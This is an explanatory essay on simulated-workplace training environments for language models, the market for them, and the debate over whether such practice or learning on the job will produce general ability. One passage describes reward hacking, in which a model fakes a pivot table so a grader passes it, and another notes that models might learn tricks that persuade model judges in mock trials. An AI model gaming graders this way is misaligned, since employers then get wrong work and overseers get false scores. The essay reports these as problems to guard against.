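# Training AI in simulated workplaces for every occupation, or letting it learn on the job

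## What a training environment is, and what learning on the job would mean

A training environment is a simulated setting in which an AI model practises tasks and gets a score for each attempt. During 2025 and 2026, developers of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, began buying and building environments that imitate offices. Before its release, a model can practise parts of a job in these environments, using copies of spreadsheet programs, customer databases or accounting software. People learn much of their job after they start it, and AI researchers disagree about whether models will have to do the same or whether enough practice beforehand can replace experience.

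### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and determine what text the model produces in response to the text it receives. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of a word across an enormous body of existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to make the correct continuation a little more probable. This gives the model broad knowledge and fluent prose. Pretraining probably does less to prepare it for office work, since the web has many finished reports but few records of the clicks, checks and corrections that went into them.

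Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and trains the model on its own attempts at tasks instead of existing text. A grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model doesn't have to be shown the right steps, but someone has to supply the task and a way to recognise success. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a market study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, traces the demand for environments to this need. Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but most tasks for reinforcement learning have to be made from scratch.

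The direction of the shift comes from comparing attempts with one another. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, group relative policy optimization, in which the model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, and the other six fail and score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The algorithm makes the words and actions in the two successes more likely and those in the six failures less likely, but limits how much one update can change these probabilities.

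If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Every step within an attempt also gets the same advantage, so a pointless click on the way to a right answer gets as much credit as the step that mattered. The credit for useless steps tends to average out only over many attempts.

### One task, from instruction to score

One example of a training environment is a copy of Excel in which a model has to build a pivot table (a summary that groups and totals the rows of a larger table) showing revenue by region. The example comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at laboratories and environment start-ups for the research group Epoch AI.

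The environment here is the copied spreadsheet program with its files, plus the actions the model can take, such as clicking, typing and opening menus. A replica is a copy of a real application or website that developers can reset after each use. Li and colleagues formally define an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, which consists of a set of possible states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, a rule for what the model gets to see, and a reward. In the spreadsheet, the state is the entire workbook, including sheets that are off the screen, and the program's code mostly determines what happens next. The model sees only part of the workbook at any moment, so it chooses each action based on everything it has seen and done so far. Training aims to maximize the expected total reward, with later rewards counting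 for less. In the pivot-table case, the model receives a single reward at the end.

The task consists of an instruction ("make a pivot table showing revenue by region from the data on the first sheet") and a grader, here a program that compares the model's table with a reference solution. The formal definition puts the reward inside the environment, but suppliers more often attach the grader to the task, which is convenient because one spreadsheet replica can support hundreds of tasks and each needs its own check. For work with no single right answer, such as a memo, the grader may be another language model that scores the attempt against a written rubric.

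A rollout is one complete attempt at the task. The model might find the columns for region and revenue, insert a pivot table, put regions in the rows and revenue in the values, and save the file. If a few revenue cells contain the text "n/a", Excel tends to count the entries in the column instead of adding them up. In one rollout, the model saves a table that shows the number of sales in each region, and the grader gives it 0. In another, it notices that the figures are implausibly small, changes the setting from count to sum, and gets 1. The replica returns to its starting state after each rollout, and a laboratory can run many copies side by side. After the update, the model is somewhat more likely to check what its table is adding up.

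The developer also hopes that a model trained to check pivot tables will become more careful with a budget or an invoice that never appeared in training. Such improvement on work outside the training set is called transfer, and the value of any single environment depends heavily on how much transfer occurs.

A model can also earn a high score without doing what the task intended, which is called reward hacking. For example, it could work out the regional totals some other way and type them into ordinary cells laid out to look like a pivot table. A grader that checks only the numbers would pass it, but the employer's table would be wrong as soon as the data changed. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently put resistance to reward hacking first among the qualities of a good environment.

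Practising on live company systems would avoid the trouble of copying them, but an AI could pay the wrong supplier or expose a patient's records by mistake. Li and colleagues cite cost, safety and privacy as reasons to simulate, and add that nobody can rewind the real world to try the same moment again. Laboratories also use environments as tests and as a source of successful rollouts for a model to imitate. But Barber and Denain quote one start-up employee who says requests for reinforcement learning outnumber requests for tests by ten or twenty to one.

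### How a model can adapt after release

Once a developer releases a model, its weights normally stay fixed, and every customer of that version uses the same ones. The model can still adapt to a particular workplace. If a company's finance team files its Welsh customers under "West" and leaves returned goods out of revenue, even a model that is perfect at pivot tables would get the company's report wrong on the first day, because it wouldn't know these conventions.

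Someone could tell the model the rule, or give it the finance team's handbook to read. The model then applies the rule for the rest of the session. This is called in-context learning. It takes effect at once and needs no training run, but it ends with the session because the model's weights don't change.

Saved notes last longer. The model, or the software around it, writes the rule down and loads it into later sessions. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, an essay from about the middle of 2025, gives the example of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, which lets the model refer to a user's earlier corrections and avoid repeating a mistake. A note helps only when the software loads it again, and it suits a rule about Wales better than the kind of judgement an experienced accountant would struggle to write down.

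The remaining possibility is to change the model's weights by training it on the work it does after release. The model then retains what it learns without being given it again, at least until later training overwrites it. Deployment-time learning, or learning on the job, means lasting improvement from work done after release, and the term usually refers to changing the weights in this way.

Reading context and loading saved notes are both ordinary product features. Developers also use data from real use to update models' weights, but in batches. The coding company Cursor can turn data from its users into training tasks, and Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, describes businesses that take open models, whose weights anyone can download, and train them further for their own purposes. In such cases, engineers collect the material, run the training and then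 release a new version. Interconnects makes the same point about the laboratories, whose more frequent releases may feel like continual learning to a customer even though the learning still happens before each release. By contrast, the essay forecast that it would take an unpredictable scientific breakthrough to build a model that could fail at a task on Tuesday and have better weights for it on Wednesday.

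### From mathematics to office software

The current wave of reinforcement learning began with o1, which OpenAI released in 2024 after training it on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. These subjects were easy to start with because a mathematics problem needs hardly any environment, and software projects often come with tests that can serve as graders. Kourabi and Patel argue that this method then drove OpenAI's progress for 18 months. By their account, the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so the gains between them came from the training that followed.

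Office work was the next large field. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and others were teaching models to use Salesforce's customer-management software, Zendesk's support desk and Cerner's health records. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI bought hundreds of replica websites to train ChatGPT Agent, which operates a browser. By the time Barber and Denain held their interviews, tasks such as filing an expense report or updating a customer record were a major area of growth. Coding environments were also becoming more like offices, with an issue tracker alongside the code.

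Laboratories build some of these environments themselves, which avoids paying a supplier's margin and keeps their training priorities confidential. They buy many others from specialist start-ups. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 such companies in January 2026, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Data-labelling firms such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing now sell environments as well, and their main advantage is that they can quickly put many professionals on a project. Software makers are another source, and they know the obscure details of their own products better than any imitator. Barber and Denain point to partnerships such as the one between Anthropic and Benchling, which makes biology software. They don't know the terms, but think it likely that the software makers in such partnerships often help create environments or tasks.

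These suppliers have since become less distinct from one another. Mercor bought the environment start-up Deeptune in July 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Another start-up, Plato, pays professionals to rebuild their own jobs as simulations, in fields including accounting, customer support and healthcare administration. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* that Plato checks both a model's result and how the model reached it, to guard against reward hacking.

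Spending on training environments is hard to establish. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year with coding and computer-use suppliers, and that this is rising fast. That estimate excludes whatever Anthropic builds in-house, so the two figures are not quite comparable. Wing also has a stake in the field; *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) lists it among the backers of one of the start-ups. For OpenAI, ForkLog reported a plan to spend about $1 billion in 2025 on human experts and environments together, rising to $8 billion by 2030.

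Newer figures come from the suppliers. Mercor took in $614 million of gross revenue in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers, according to financial documents that The Information saw. Environments are only part of the work that revenue covers. In October 2026 another supplier, micro1, committed $1 billion over 12 months to buying and licensing companies' internal records, from which it builds environments. *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the records it seeks include operating procedures, project histories and records of how teams make decisions. Neither figure measures what a laboratory spends on environments, but micro1 presumably expects laboratories to buy the ones it builds.

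### The open question

Micro1's purchases are a bet that simulations can reproduce even the peculiarities of individual companies. Foody, who runs Mercor, counts more than 800 occupations in the United States, each with workflows on which nobody has yet evaluated a model. He says a professional knows both how to do a task and how a particular company does it, and that a model lacking either kind of knowledge will fail in real use. Much of the company-specific knowledge belongs to the long tail of work, the many tasks that are each rare or peculiar to one employer but together make up a large share of what people do.

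By contrast, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed hold what they call the "big world hypothesis". As Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises it, the world is vastly more complex than any model or simulator, so whatever a model has learned will need continual updating. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that learn continuously from their own experience. Foody sells training before release, and Sutton and Javed hope to make it insufficient, so both sides have a stake in the answer. They disagree about whether practice in simulated workplaces can prepare models for the long tail of real work, either by covering enough tasks or by teaching skills that transfer to new ones, or whether it only postpones the day when models have to learn on the job.

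## Deciding what the training is for: a catalogue of skills or general ability

A laboratory that buys an environment for tax filing might only want a model that can file taxes, in which case it will need other environments for payroll and audits. Or it might want to add variety to the training, hoping that enough varied practice will make the model good at work that nobody simulated. The same purchase serves both aims, but they need different tests. A catalogue of skills can be tested with new tasks of the kinds the model practised, while general ability has to be tested on kinds of work that the training left out, which include most of the long tail. Much of the public argument about these aims has taken place in the essays and interviews of Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI.

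### Covering jobs one by one

*Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger invertedpassion (2026), describes how suppliers build the catalogue. They divide the economy into sectors and sub-sectors until they reach a single workflow, such as a cross-border leveraged buyout (buying a foreign company mostly with borrowed money). They then hire someone who does this for a living to design the documents, spreadsheets and success criteria. Laboratories buy the resulting environments by the thousand. The post puts the whole data-generation industry at $10 billion.

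Foody (2025), in *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine*, makes the business case for having experts teach models. Individuals and companies pay to have taxes filed millions of times, but an expert only has to teach a model once. He expects demand for human teachers to last as long as people can do tasks that agents (models that carry out work on their own) cannot. In one project he describes, 100 people looked for mistakes made by an agent using a tool. At first everyone found them easily, but six months later only 20 could. The team then gave the agent more tools and set tasks that would take a person over ten hours, and all 100 could contribute again.

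Foody's company, Mercor, sells the work of such people, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The result is also hard to interpret, because the new tasks were longer as well as different, and Foody doesn't say whether the agent did better on them than it would have six months earlier. If it did, some of the earlier training had transferred, and the catalogue might get easier to extend as it grew.

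Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken made a much bolder claim in May 2025, in Patel's interview *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*. They said white-collar work would probably be automatable within five years even if research stalled, which neither expected, and models never became general. They argued that developers could collect data on each job and, if necessary, teach the model each task individually, because the data would cost so much less than the salaries at stake. Both men are researchers at Anthropic, which buys environments and sells the models trained in them.

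Douglas attached a large condition, that developers have enough of the right kinds of data. When Patel asked what he was imagining, he talked about pretraining on every screen in America. A model trained that way might sometimes succeed at a long project, and its developers could then grade it on simple outcomes, such as whether a website stays up and people like it, without needing a grader for every small step. Micro1's purchases of company records go only a little way in this direction.

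The comparison with salaries is also weaker for rare tasks. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a dinner with a biologist who had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there replied that image classification was a textbook problem they could easily train for. Patel objects that the training would have to fit how one particular lab prepares its slides, and that the next small task in the same job would need its own training. Total salaries can be enormous even if no single task of this kind is worth building an environment for. Douglas and Bricken's claim seems most plausible for work that thousands of employers do in much the same way.

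### Patel's dilemma

In the same essay, Patel turned the catalogue into an argument about how close human-level AI is. By human-level AI (he writes "AGI", for artificial general intelligence) he means, roughly, a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. His target was people who expected this soon and were also enthusiastic about scaling up reinforcement learning. The argument goes:

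1. Laboratories are training particular skills into models before release, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel.
2. Either models will soon learn on the job in a self-directed way, or they won't.
3. If they will, the practice is pointless, because they could pick up these skills at work.
4. If they won't, human-level AI is not near, because jobs depend on skills and context that people learn by doing them.

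Conclusion: either the practice is pointless or human-level AI is not near.

The conclusion follows from the steps, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Patel took the laboratories' spending as a hint that they expect models to keep generalizing poorly.

Step 2 is weaker than it looks because both "soon" and "learn on the job" are matters of degree. Patel predicted that laboratories would release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that the human-level version might take another five to ten years. For much of that time, a model might learn an employer's filing conventions well but a whole profession badly. Practice before release would still be useful then, and it would give a company that expects models to learn on the job by 2030 something to sell in 2027.

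A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site thought OpenAI's hiring of Wall Street staff to produce training data was more likely a sign of a specialized product for high-paying customers than of its general approach to human-level AI. The commenter said that buying data from a much more diverse section of the economy would be evidence against this view. Suppliers do now cover much more of the economy, but I doubt that this settles the matter, since a laboratory might buy widely just because it has many kinds of customer.

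Step 3, that practice is pointless for a model that can learn on the job, is too strong when applied to common tools. Without prior training, such a model would have to learn to use a browser again for each customer, while training it once beforehand can serve every copy. Patel accepts this for browsers and terminals, so his argument depends on skills that differ between companies. He thinks people underestimate how many of those a job requires.

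He also points out that people don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might use. Bricken had disputed this comparison in the 2025 interview, saying that someone opening Photoshop for the first time would struggle and would probably look for a demonstration to imitate. Patel replied that models surely get that much data on every task already. Douglas conceded there was no evidence that models learn from as few examples as people do.

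Robotics shows the same gap, and the two sides explain it differently. People can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little training, so Patel concludes that robots lack a good learner. Douglas thinks robotics lags behind coding mainly because programmers' work is on the internet and there is no equivalent record of people's movements. Both could be right. A slow learner can get by with plenty of data, but data for the long tail is hard to collect.

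Step 4 has held up worst. Some people who expect rapid progress reply that models don't need to learn on the job yet if they can do AI research, because automated researchers could then discover how to make models learn. In December 2025 Patel called this "super implausible". He doubted that a system without a child's basic ability to learn would solve a problem people had worked on for most of a century. He also thought the labs weren't acting as if they believed it, because they were teaching models to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides, which isn't necessary for automating AI research.

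Eleven months later, Patel (2026) had changed his mind about automated research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He was impressed by AI's progress in fields where a program can check the answers, and by evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. Part of that evidence came from METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months inside Anthropic. According to invertedpassion's summary of METR's report, the rate of progress in Anthropic's AI research had roughly doubled since October 2025, mostly because of the company's own use of AI. The summary also includes a warning that Anthropic withheld many data points and was about to go public.

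Patel's opinion of current models has changed much less. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are famous problems in mathematics, but can't be his video editor. He no longer infers from this that human-level AI is far off. AI research has measurable targets, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and methods developed for one target often work elsewhere. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of work on translation. If he's right, models that are poor at learning on the job could still lead quickly to human-level AI, and step 4 fails. His remark about slides still stands, so laboratories must have some other reason to teach office work.

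### The precedent of GPT-2

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave such a reason in February 2026, in Patel's interview *We are near the end of the exponential*. He said Anthropic wants a lot of varied data in reinforcement learning so that the model will generalize. It isn't trying to teach every possible skill, just as it doesn't try to show a model every possible combination of words in pretraining. Patel made his remark about slides two months earlier, against the defence based on automated research. The remark doesn't apply to Amodei's reason, because slides are as good a source of variety as many other tasks.

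Amodei's precedent is the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early OpenAI models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of literary text, which he remembers as fan fiction, and its improvement on that text didn't carry over well to other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, and it began to generalize. It could continue a list of house sizes and prices, in effect doing a rough linear regression, even though it had never seen that exact list. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is broadening in the same way, from math contests to code and now to many other tasks.

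The precedent is compatible with both aims. GPT-2 did better partly because its training covered more, so fewer tests fell far outside it. The house prices are better evidence of generalization, though the web presumably contained many other lists of houses. A model that had practised most occupations might also look general because few tests fell far outside its training. That could be enough to sell it to most employers, but it would be little evidence of how well the model would do tasks peculiar to one employer.

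Variety is also much harder to find in environments than in text. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) tried to estimate how much practice a larger training run would need. They wrote for Mechanize, a company that builds environments, and their post ends by advertising jobs there. Their precedent is GPT-3, which could take on a new task after a few examples in its prompt, whereas earlier models had usually needed further training. They say reinforcement learning is still at that earlier stage, and that models' skills break down outside the settings where they practised them. They predict that training on thousands of diverse environments will produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

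The post's estimate starts from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes a problem, they would take a person about six years of continuous work. This stage of training took about 6 × 10²³ calculations. Increasing that a thousandfold, to 6 × 10²⁶, would roughly match what leading developers use for pretraining. If developers kept the number of attempts and repeats per problem the same, they would need tasks that would take a person about 6,000 years. The post rounds this to on the order of 10,000 years, comparable to the effort that went into the video game GTA V.

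This calculation gives the number of tasks needed to use up a pretraining-sized budget. Nobody knows how many are needed to produce general ability, and we can't work that out from this calculation.

To get so many tasks, Barnett and colleagues propose "replication training", in which a model receives a detailed specification and has to write a program that behaves exactly like an existing one. Plenty of software is available to copy, and the work gives models practice in following long instructions and recovering from mistakes. But they admit that good tests take a lot of engineering, and they doubt that the method would make models competent at management or at planning outside software. One of them, Ege Erdil, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), though he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion producing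 AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%.

Patel points out in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay from June 2026, that a laboratory can't reset an election campaign or the founding of a rocket company and run it thousands of times. Skill at these would have to transfer from work that the laboratory can simulate. Amodei had told Patel that models already generalize substantially from work with checkable results to work without them, though Amodei was a little unsure about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

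Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested a less flattering explanation for the choice of environments to Patel in November 2025. He said researchers want a new model to score well on the standard tests, so they draw on those tests when they design its training, probably without meaning to. If models also generalize poorly, this could explain why they do better on tests than at real work. High scores would then be poor evidence of general ability. They would also be weak evidence that the training covered the skills a job needs, unless the tests resembled that job.

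### Practice at learning

Another commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggested that varied practice might teach models to learn on the job. A model that has worked in enough unfamiliar programs may get better at learning the next one. If so, the practice dismissed as pointless in step 3 of the dilemma helps produce the ability to learn.

By June 2026 Patel held a version of this view himself. He wrote that reinforcement learning had made models competent enough to start gaining experience in real work, much as pretraining had made them competent enough for reinforcement learning. He still thought models would need lasting changes to their weights, while optimists at the laboratories hope that in-context learning will be enough. He compared today's models to a brilliant graduate student who is given more and more classroom case studies but never allowed to take an internship.

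Sutton is more sceptical of the whole approach. Patel put a version of his objection to Amodei, though he wasn't sure Sutton would phrase it that way. He said that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and special environments to learn Excel. Amodei agreed that it is puzzling that models need so much more data than people, but guessed that it doesn't matter. A model starts from random weights, whereas evolution has already shaped a baby's brain, so training may have to supply some of what people get from evolution as well as some of what they learn in a lifetime. If so, a model could learn slowly before release and still learn quickly afterwards.

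Sutton and Javed's objection rests on their big world hypothesis, and Sequoia Capital reports that they call synthetic data "a big mistake". Adding environments wouldn't fully meet this objection, because each one leaves out things that its builders didn't think of. But pilots learn useful things in flight simulators that leave out a great deal. Simulated practice will be incomplete because the world is complex, and it takes experiments to find out how much the missing parts matter.

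Some people who train models are fairly optimistic about this. Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) brought together Beren Millidge of Zyphra, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, whose employers all have a commercial interest in model training. Patel asked which technical obstacle would most likely be the reason if there were still no superintelligence in 2036. Millidge answered that AI might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment but never carry that ability over to the real world. He thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already generalizes in practice. Schulman agreed, and added that people often think a new model is human-level AI, then find after a month or so that it starts to feel dumb.

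In an earlier blog post, which Patel quoted in 2025, Millidge said that benchmark gains also reflected billions of dollars paid to experts for questions and answers aimed at exactly the abilities the benchmarks test. The two statements are compatible, but together they show how hard it is to tell from a rising score what a model has learned.

A smooth rise in a model's average score doesn't show whether it is gaining general ability or separate skills. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese news report on the discussion, O'Neill said that a model may jump from passing a particular task 0.5% of the time to passing it 90% of the time. The average over dozens of tasks can still rise smoothly, so a smooth curve could come from many separate skills that the model picked up one after another. O'Neill also credited some of the progress to generalization to longer tasks. Millidge said that an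 earlier stage of training, on synthetic examples of reasoning, already takes a model about 80% of the way to its final state. Some of the credit that people give to environments may belong to that earlier stage.

### What would tell the two aims apart

A good experiment would withhold entire occupations and programs from training. Researchers could start several models from the same weights, train them with the same amount of computing power and vary only the number of different environments they practise in. If scores on the withheld occupations kept rising with variety, that would suggest the training was building general ability. If scores improved only on tasks similar to the practised ones, that would suggest it was teaching a catalogue of separate skills, and each new occupation would probably need about as many environments as the last.

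Comparing commercial models can't replace this experiment. GPT-6 does basically everything better than GPT-3, as Patel says, but the two differ in far more than their practice environments. Continued spending on environments is also weak evidence, because a laboratory would keep buying them whether each new skill needed its own environment or every environment improved the model at everything.

Learning speed needs a separate test. The commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site who defended varied practice proposed checking whether models with more varied practice pick up new tasks faster after release, without further training. Patel suggests measuring how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, which people do quickly. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on the Steam store in 2027, but for this test, the number of hours a model played would matter more than whether it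 won, as would whether it had trained on similar games. For office work, researchers could give a model unfamiliar accounting software and its manual, then count the attempts it needs before it can reliably close a month's books. If models with more varied practice needed fewer attempts, the practice would have taught them something about how to learn.

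## Choosing which jobs and tasks can be simulated

A laboratory that wants to cover every occupation, or to withhold some as a test, needs a list of occupations. Researchers usually start from O*NET, a free database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Its over 900 occupation profiles cover more than 55,000 kinds of job. Each profile includes task statements, which describe a duty in one sentence. O*NET groups the roughly 19,000 statements into about 2,000 detailed work activities, those into 325 broader ones, and those into 41 very general ones, such as getting information. A laboratory can therefore start with the whole economy and narrow its choice to a single duty.

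In the latest release, O*NET's *Task Statements* file has 18,838 entries, each linked to one occupation. A task counts as "core" if it scores at least 67% for relevance and at least 3 out of 5 for importance. The ratings come mostly from people who do the work. The Department of Labor says the project surveys employees at a random sample of workplaces. It covers about 200 occupations a year, so a full round takes four or five years.

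One way to choose occupations is to start with the work that pays the most in total. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) did this for an OpenAI test of professional work. It took the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP and, within each, selected the occupations with the largest total wages among those with at least 60% digital tasks, which gave 44 occupations. Experienced professionals then wrote at least 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own past work. The test left out tasks that need proprietary software, private personal data, extensive tacit knowledge or conversations with other people. These are all hard to reproduce, but they also account for much of what differs between employers.

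Most developers have been less systematic. For *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match tasks from 43 tests of AI agents to occupations. The tests concentrated heavily on computer and mathematical work, which makes up 7.6% of US employment. The researchers estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but only 1.4% and 0.3% of the test tasks came from these fields. They think developers favour work with simple instructions and easily checked results. They studied tests, but note that tests also influence what developers train on.

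### The RL Feasibility Index

A laboratory choosing its next environments wants to know which of the neglected tasks it could simulate. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, tried to estimate this for the whole US economy. Their RL Feasibility Index covers 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations. A language model (Gemini 3.8 Flash in the main version) rates how feasible it would be to train a model on each task with reinforcement learning, based on the task statement and the occupation's title.

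The model first checks whether the task can be done without a body. If it can't, the task gets a score of 0 and the model stops there. This physical gate rules out 43.9% of the tasks with valid scores, which leaves 10,045. For each of these, the model describes the main output and the likely obstacles, then scores the task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, writing a justification before each score. The last column of the table gives the average score among tasks that passed the gate.

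| Dimension | Meaning of a 1 | Meaning of a 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Only rare experts can judge the result, and they disagree | A program can check the result completely | 5.2 |
| Simulability | The task needs live markets or real people with something at stake | The setting is already digital and very cheap to copy | 5.6 |
| Observability | Crucial information is tacit or physical | All the information is available in digital form | 5.8 |
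| Variability | Every instance is unique | All instances have the same structure | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | The task takes dozens of decisions that depend on earlier ones | The task takes a single step | 5.4 |
| Feedback | Feedback is rare, late and only about the whole | Feedback is immediate and specific to each step | 5.9 |
| Tool access | The work needs complex proprietary screens | The work is pure text or code, or software can do it directly | 6.6 |
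| Output | There is no tangible product to grade | The product is self-contained and easy to inspect | 6.6 |

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink calculate the task's index by taking the mean of the eight scores, subtracting 1, dividing by 9 and multiplying by 100. This converts the scale from 1 to 10 into one from 0 to 100. A task with a mean score of 7 gets an index of (7 − 1) / 9 × 100, or 66.7.

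An occupation's index is the average over its tasks, weighted by how important workers say each task is. Suppose an occupation had only two tasks, one with an index of 66.7 and an importance of 4, and a physical one with an index of 0 and an importance of 2. Its index would be (4 × 66.7 + 2 × 0) / 6, or 44.4, while a simple average would give 33.3. The weights hardly matter for real occupations, where the weighted and unweighted indexes have a correlation of 0.9995.

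Data entry keyers score highest, at 76, just ahead of proofreaders and payroll clerks. Computer and mathematical occupations average 56, office and administrative support 53, and construction 8. Forty-seven occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, score zero because all of their tasks fail the gate.

The index also gives high scores to some jobs that involve little writing, such as power plant operator, railroad conductor and air traffic controller, because their instruments show the results of each action quickly and their outcomes are easy to check. These jobs score low on an older, widely used index based on whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. More surprisingly, marriage and family therapists score slightly above the median occupation. But the median is only about 29, because so many occupations include physical tasks, so an above-median score can mean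 little more than that the work is not physical.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink matched the index to 94.5 million US job records to compare levels of seniority. The average score rises from 37 for entry-level workers to 43 at mid-career, then falls to 34 for executives. Each worker receives the score of their whole occupation, so a junior accountant and a senior one count as equally trainable. Mid-career workers are therefore more often in high-scoring occupations, but the data can't show whether their own tasks are easier to simulate than those of their junior colleagues.

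### What the scores can't show

Nobody built an environment or trained a model to produce the index. A score of 76 isn't a success rate or an estimate of how many hours an environment would take to build. Each score also includes a forecast of progress in AI, because the instructions called for a judgement based on methods that exist now or could plausibly exist within five years.

The choice of scoring model makes little difference to the rankings. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the exercise with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, the three sets of occupation scores had pairwise correlations of 0.965 to 0.971. The models also agreed on the physical gate for about 94% to 95% of tasks. GLM-5.3 gave the average occupation a score of 33, against 29 from the other two. This is reassuring because an earlier replication of the older index found that leading models agreed on only 57% to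 73% of the labels. But all three models worked from the same instructions and one-sentence descriptions, and they probably learned from much of the same text, so they could easily share a mistake.

Human ratings provide little evidence for or against the new index. Across all occupations, the index has a correlation of 0.854 with human ratings of how much time language models could save, but much of that comes from agreement that models can't do physical work such as bricklaying. Among tasks that pass the gate, the correlation is −0.102. This doesn't refute the index, because the human raters were answering a different question, but nobody has yet checked its ranking of digital work against anything independent. A direct check would be to build environments for a random sample of tasks with high and low scores, then compare how many hours each took to build and how much it improved the model.

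### Repeating a task from the same start

In his June 2026 essay on learning on the job, Patel argued that a task has to be "grindable" as well as checkable, by which he means that a laboratory can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting state. With a coding task, a thousand copies of a model can each get an identical copy of the software project and try to add the same missing feature. Willison (2025) quoted a similar condition from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said an environment must allow new attempts, allow a lot of them, and have some way to reward them.

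Models need many attempts at a task because they learn slowly during training. The attempts need to start from the same conditions because methods such as group relative policy optimization compare each attempt's score with the others. If one attempt at a sale starts with an eager customer and another with a furious one, the scores may differ for reasons unrelated to what the model did. Such differences average out over enough attempts, but a laboratory will have few attempts at a task that is hard to repeat.

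Patel used this condition to explain why models had been slower to learn computer use than coding. Checking whether a model ordered the right item from Amazon is easy, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand bots trying the same checkout. Replicas solve this problem but take a lot of labour to build. Patel expected computer use to improve greatly once models could build accurate replicas themselves. He mentioned other obstacles, such as the shortage of good visual data in pretraining and the length of video. An hour of video takes up about a million tokens (the fragments of text or image that a model processes).

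Models have since become very good at short computer tasks. OSWorld-Verified tests them on 369 tasks in a virtual desktop, which testers can copy and reset. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) put Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%, well above the 72.4% that gentic.news gives for people. Models do less well on OSWorld 2.0, which has longer workflows. Steel.dev lists a run in which Claude Opus 5 earned 68% of the partial credit but fully completed only 31% of the tasks. These results fit Patel's view that models improve where practice is repeatable, though the leaderboards don't show which training produced the scores. They also suggest that repeatability isn't enough, since a laboratory can reset a long workflow as easily as a short one.

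Litigation is much harder to repeat. A verdict is a clear result, but it can take years to arrive, and nobody can try the same case again with a different opening argument. Old case files don't help much, because they record only how the other side answered the arguments the lawyers actually made. A laboratory could stage mock trials with other models as the judge and opposing counsel, so that every attempt starts from the same file. But the model being trained would be learning to persuade those models, and it might learn tricks that wouldn't work on any human judge.

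An election campaign has a clear result too, but thousands of decisions and outside events contribute to it. Some parts of the work are easier to repeat. For example, a campaign can send different versions of a fundraising email to random groups of supporters and count the donations within a day. This is fairly close to making many attempts from the same starting point, although it uses up real supporters' patience. There is no comparable way to test whether to run or how to respond to a scandal.

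Building a company may be the hardest job to simulate. The results take years, and each decision changes which decisions come next, so even a founder who succeeds may not know which of them mattered. A lab could write a business simulation and reset it at will, but the simulated customers and competitors would behave as its designers imagined, so a model could excel in the simulation and still be a poor founder.

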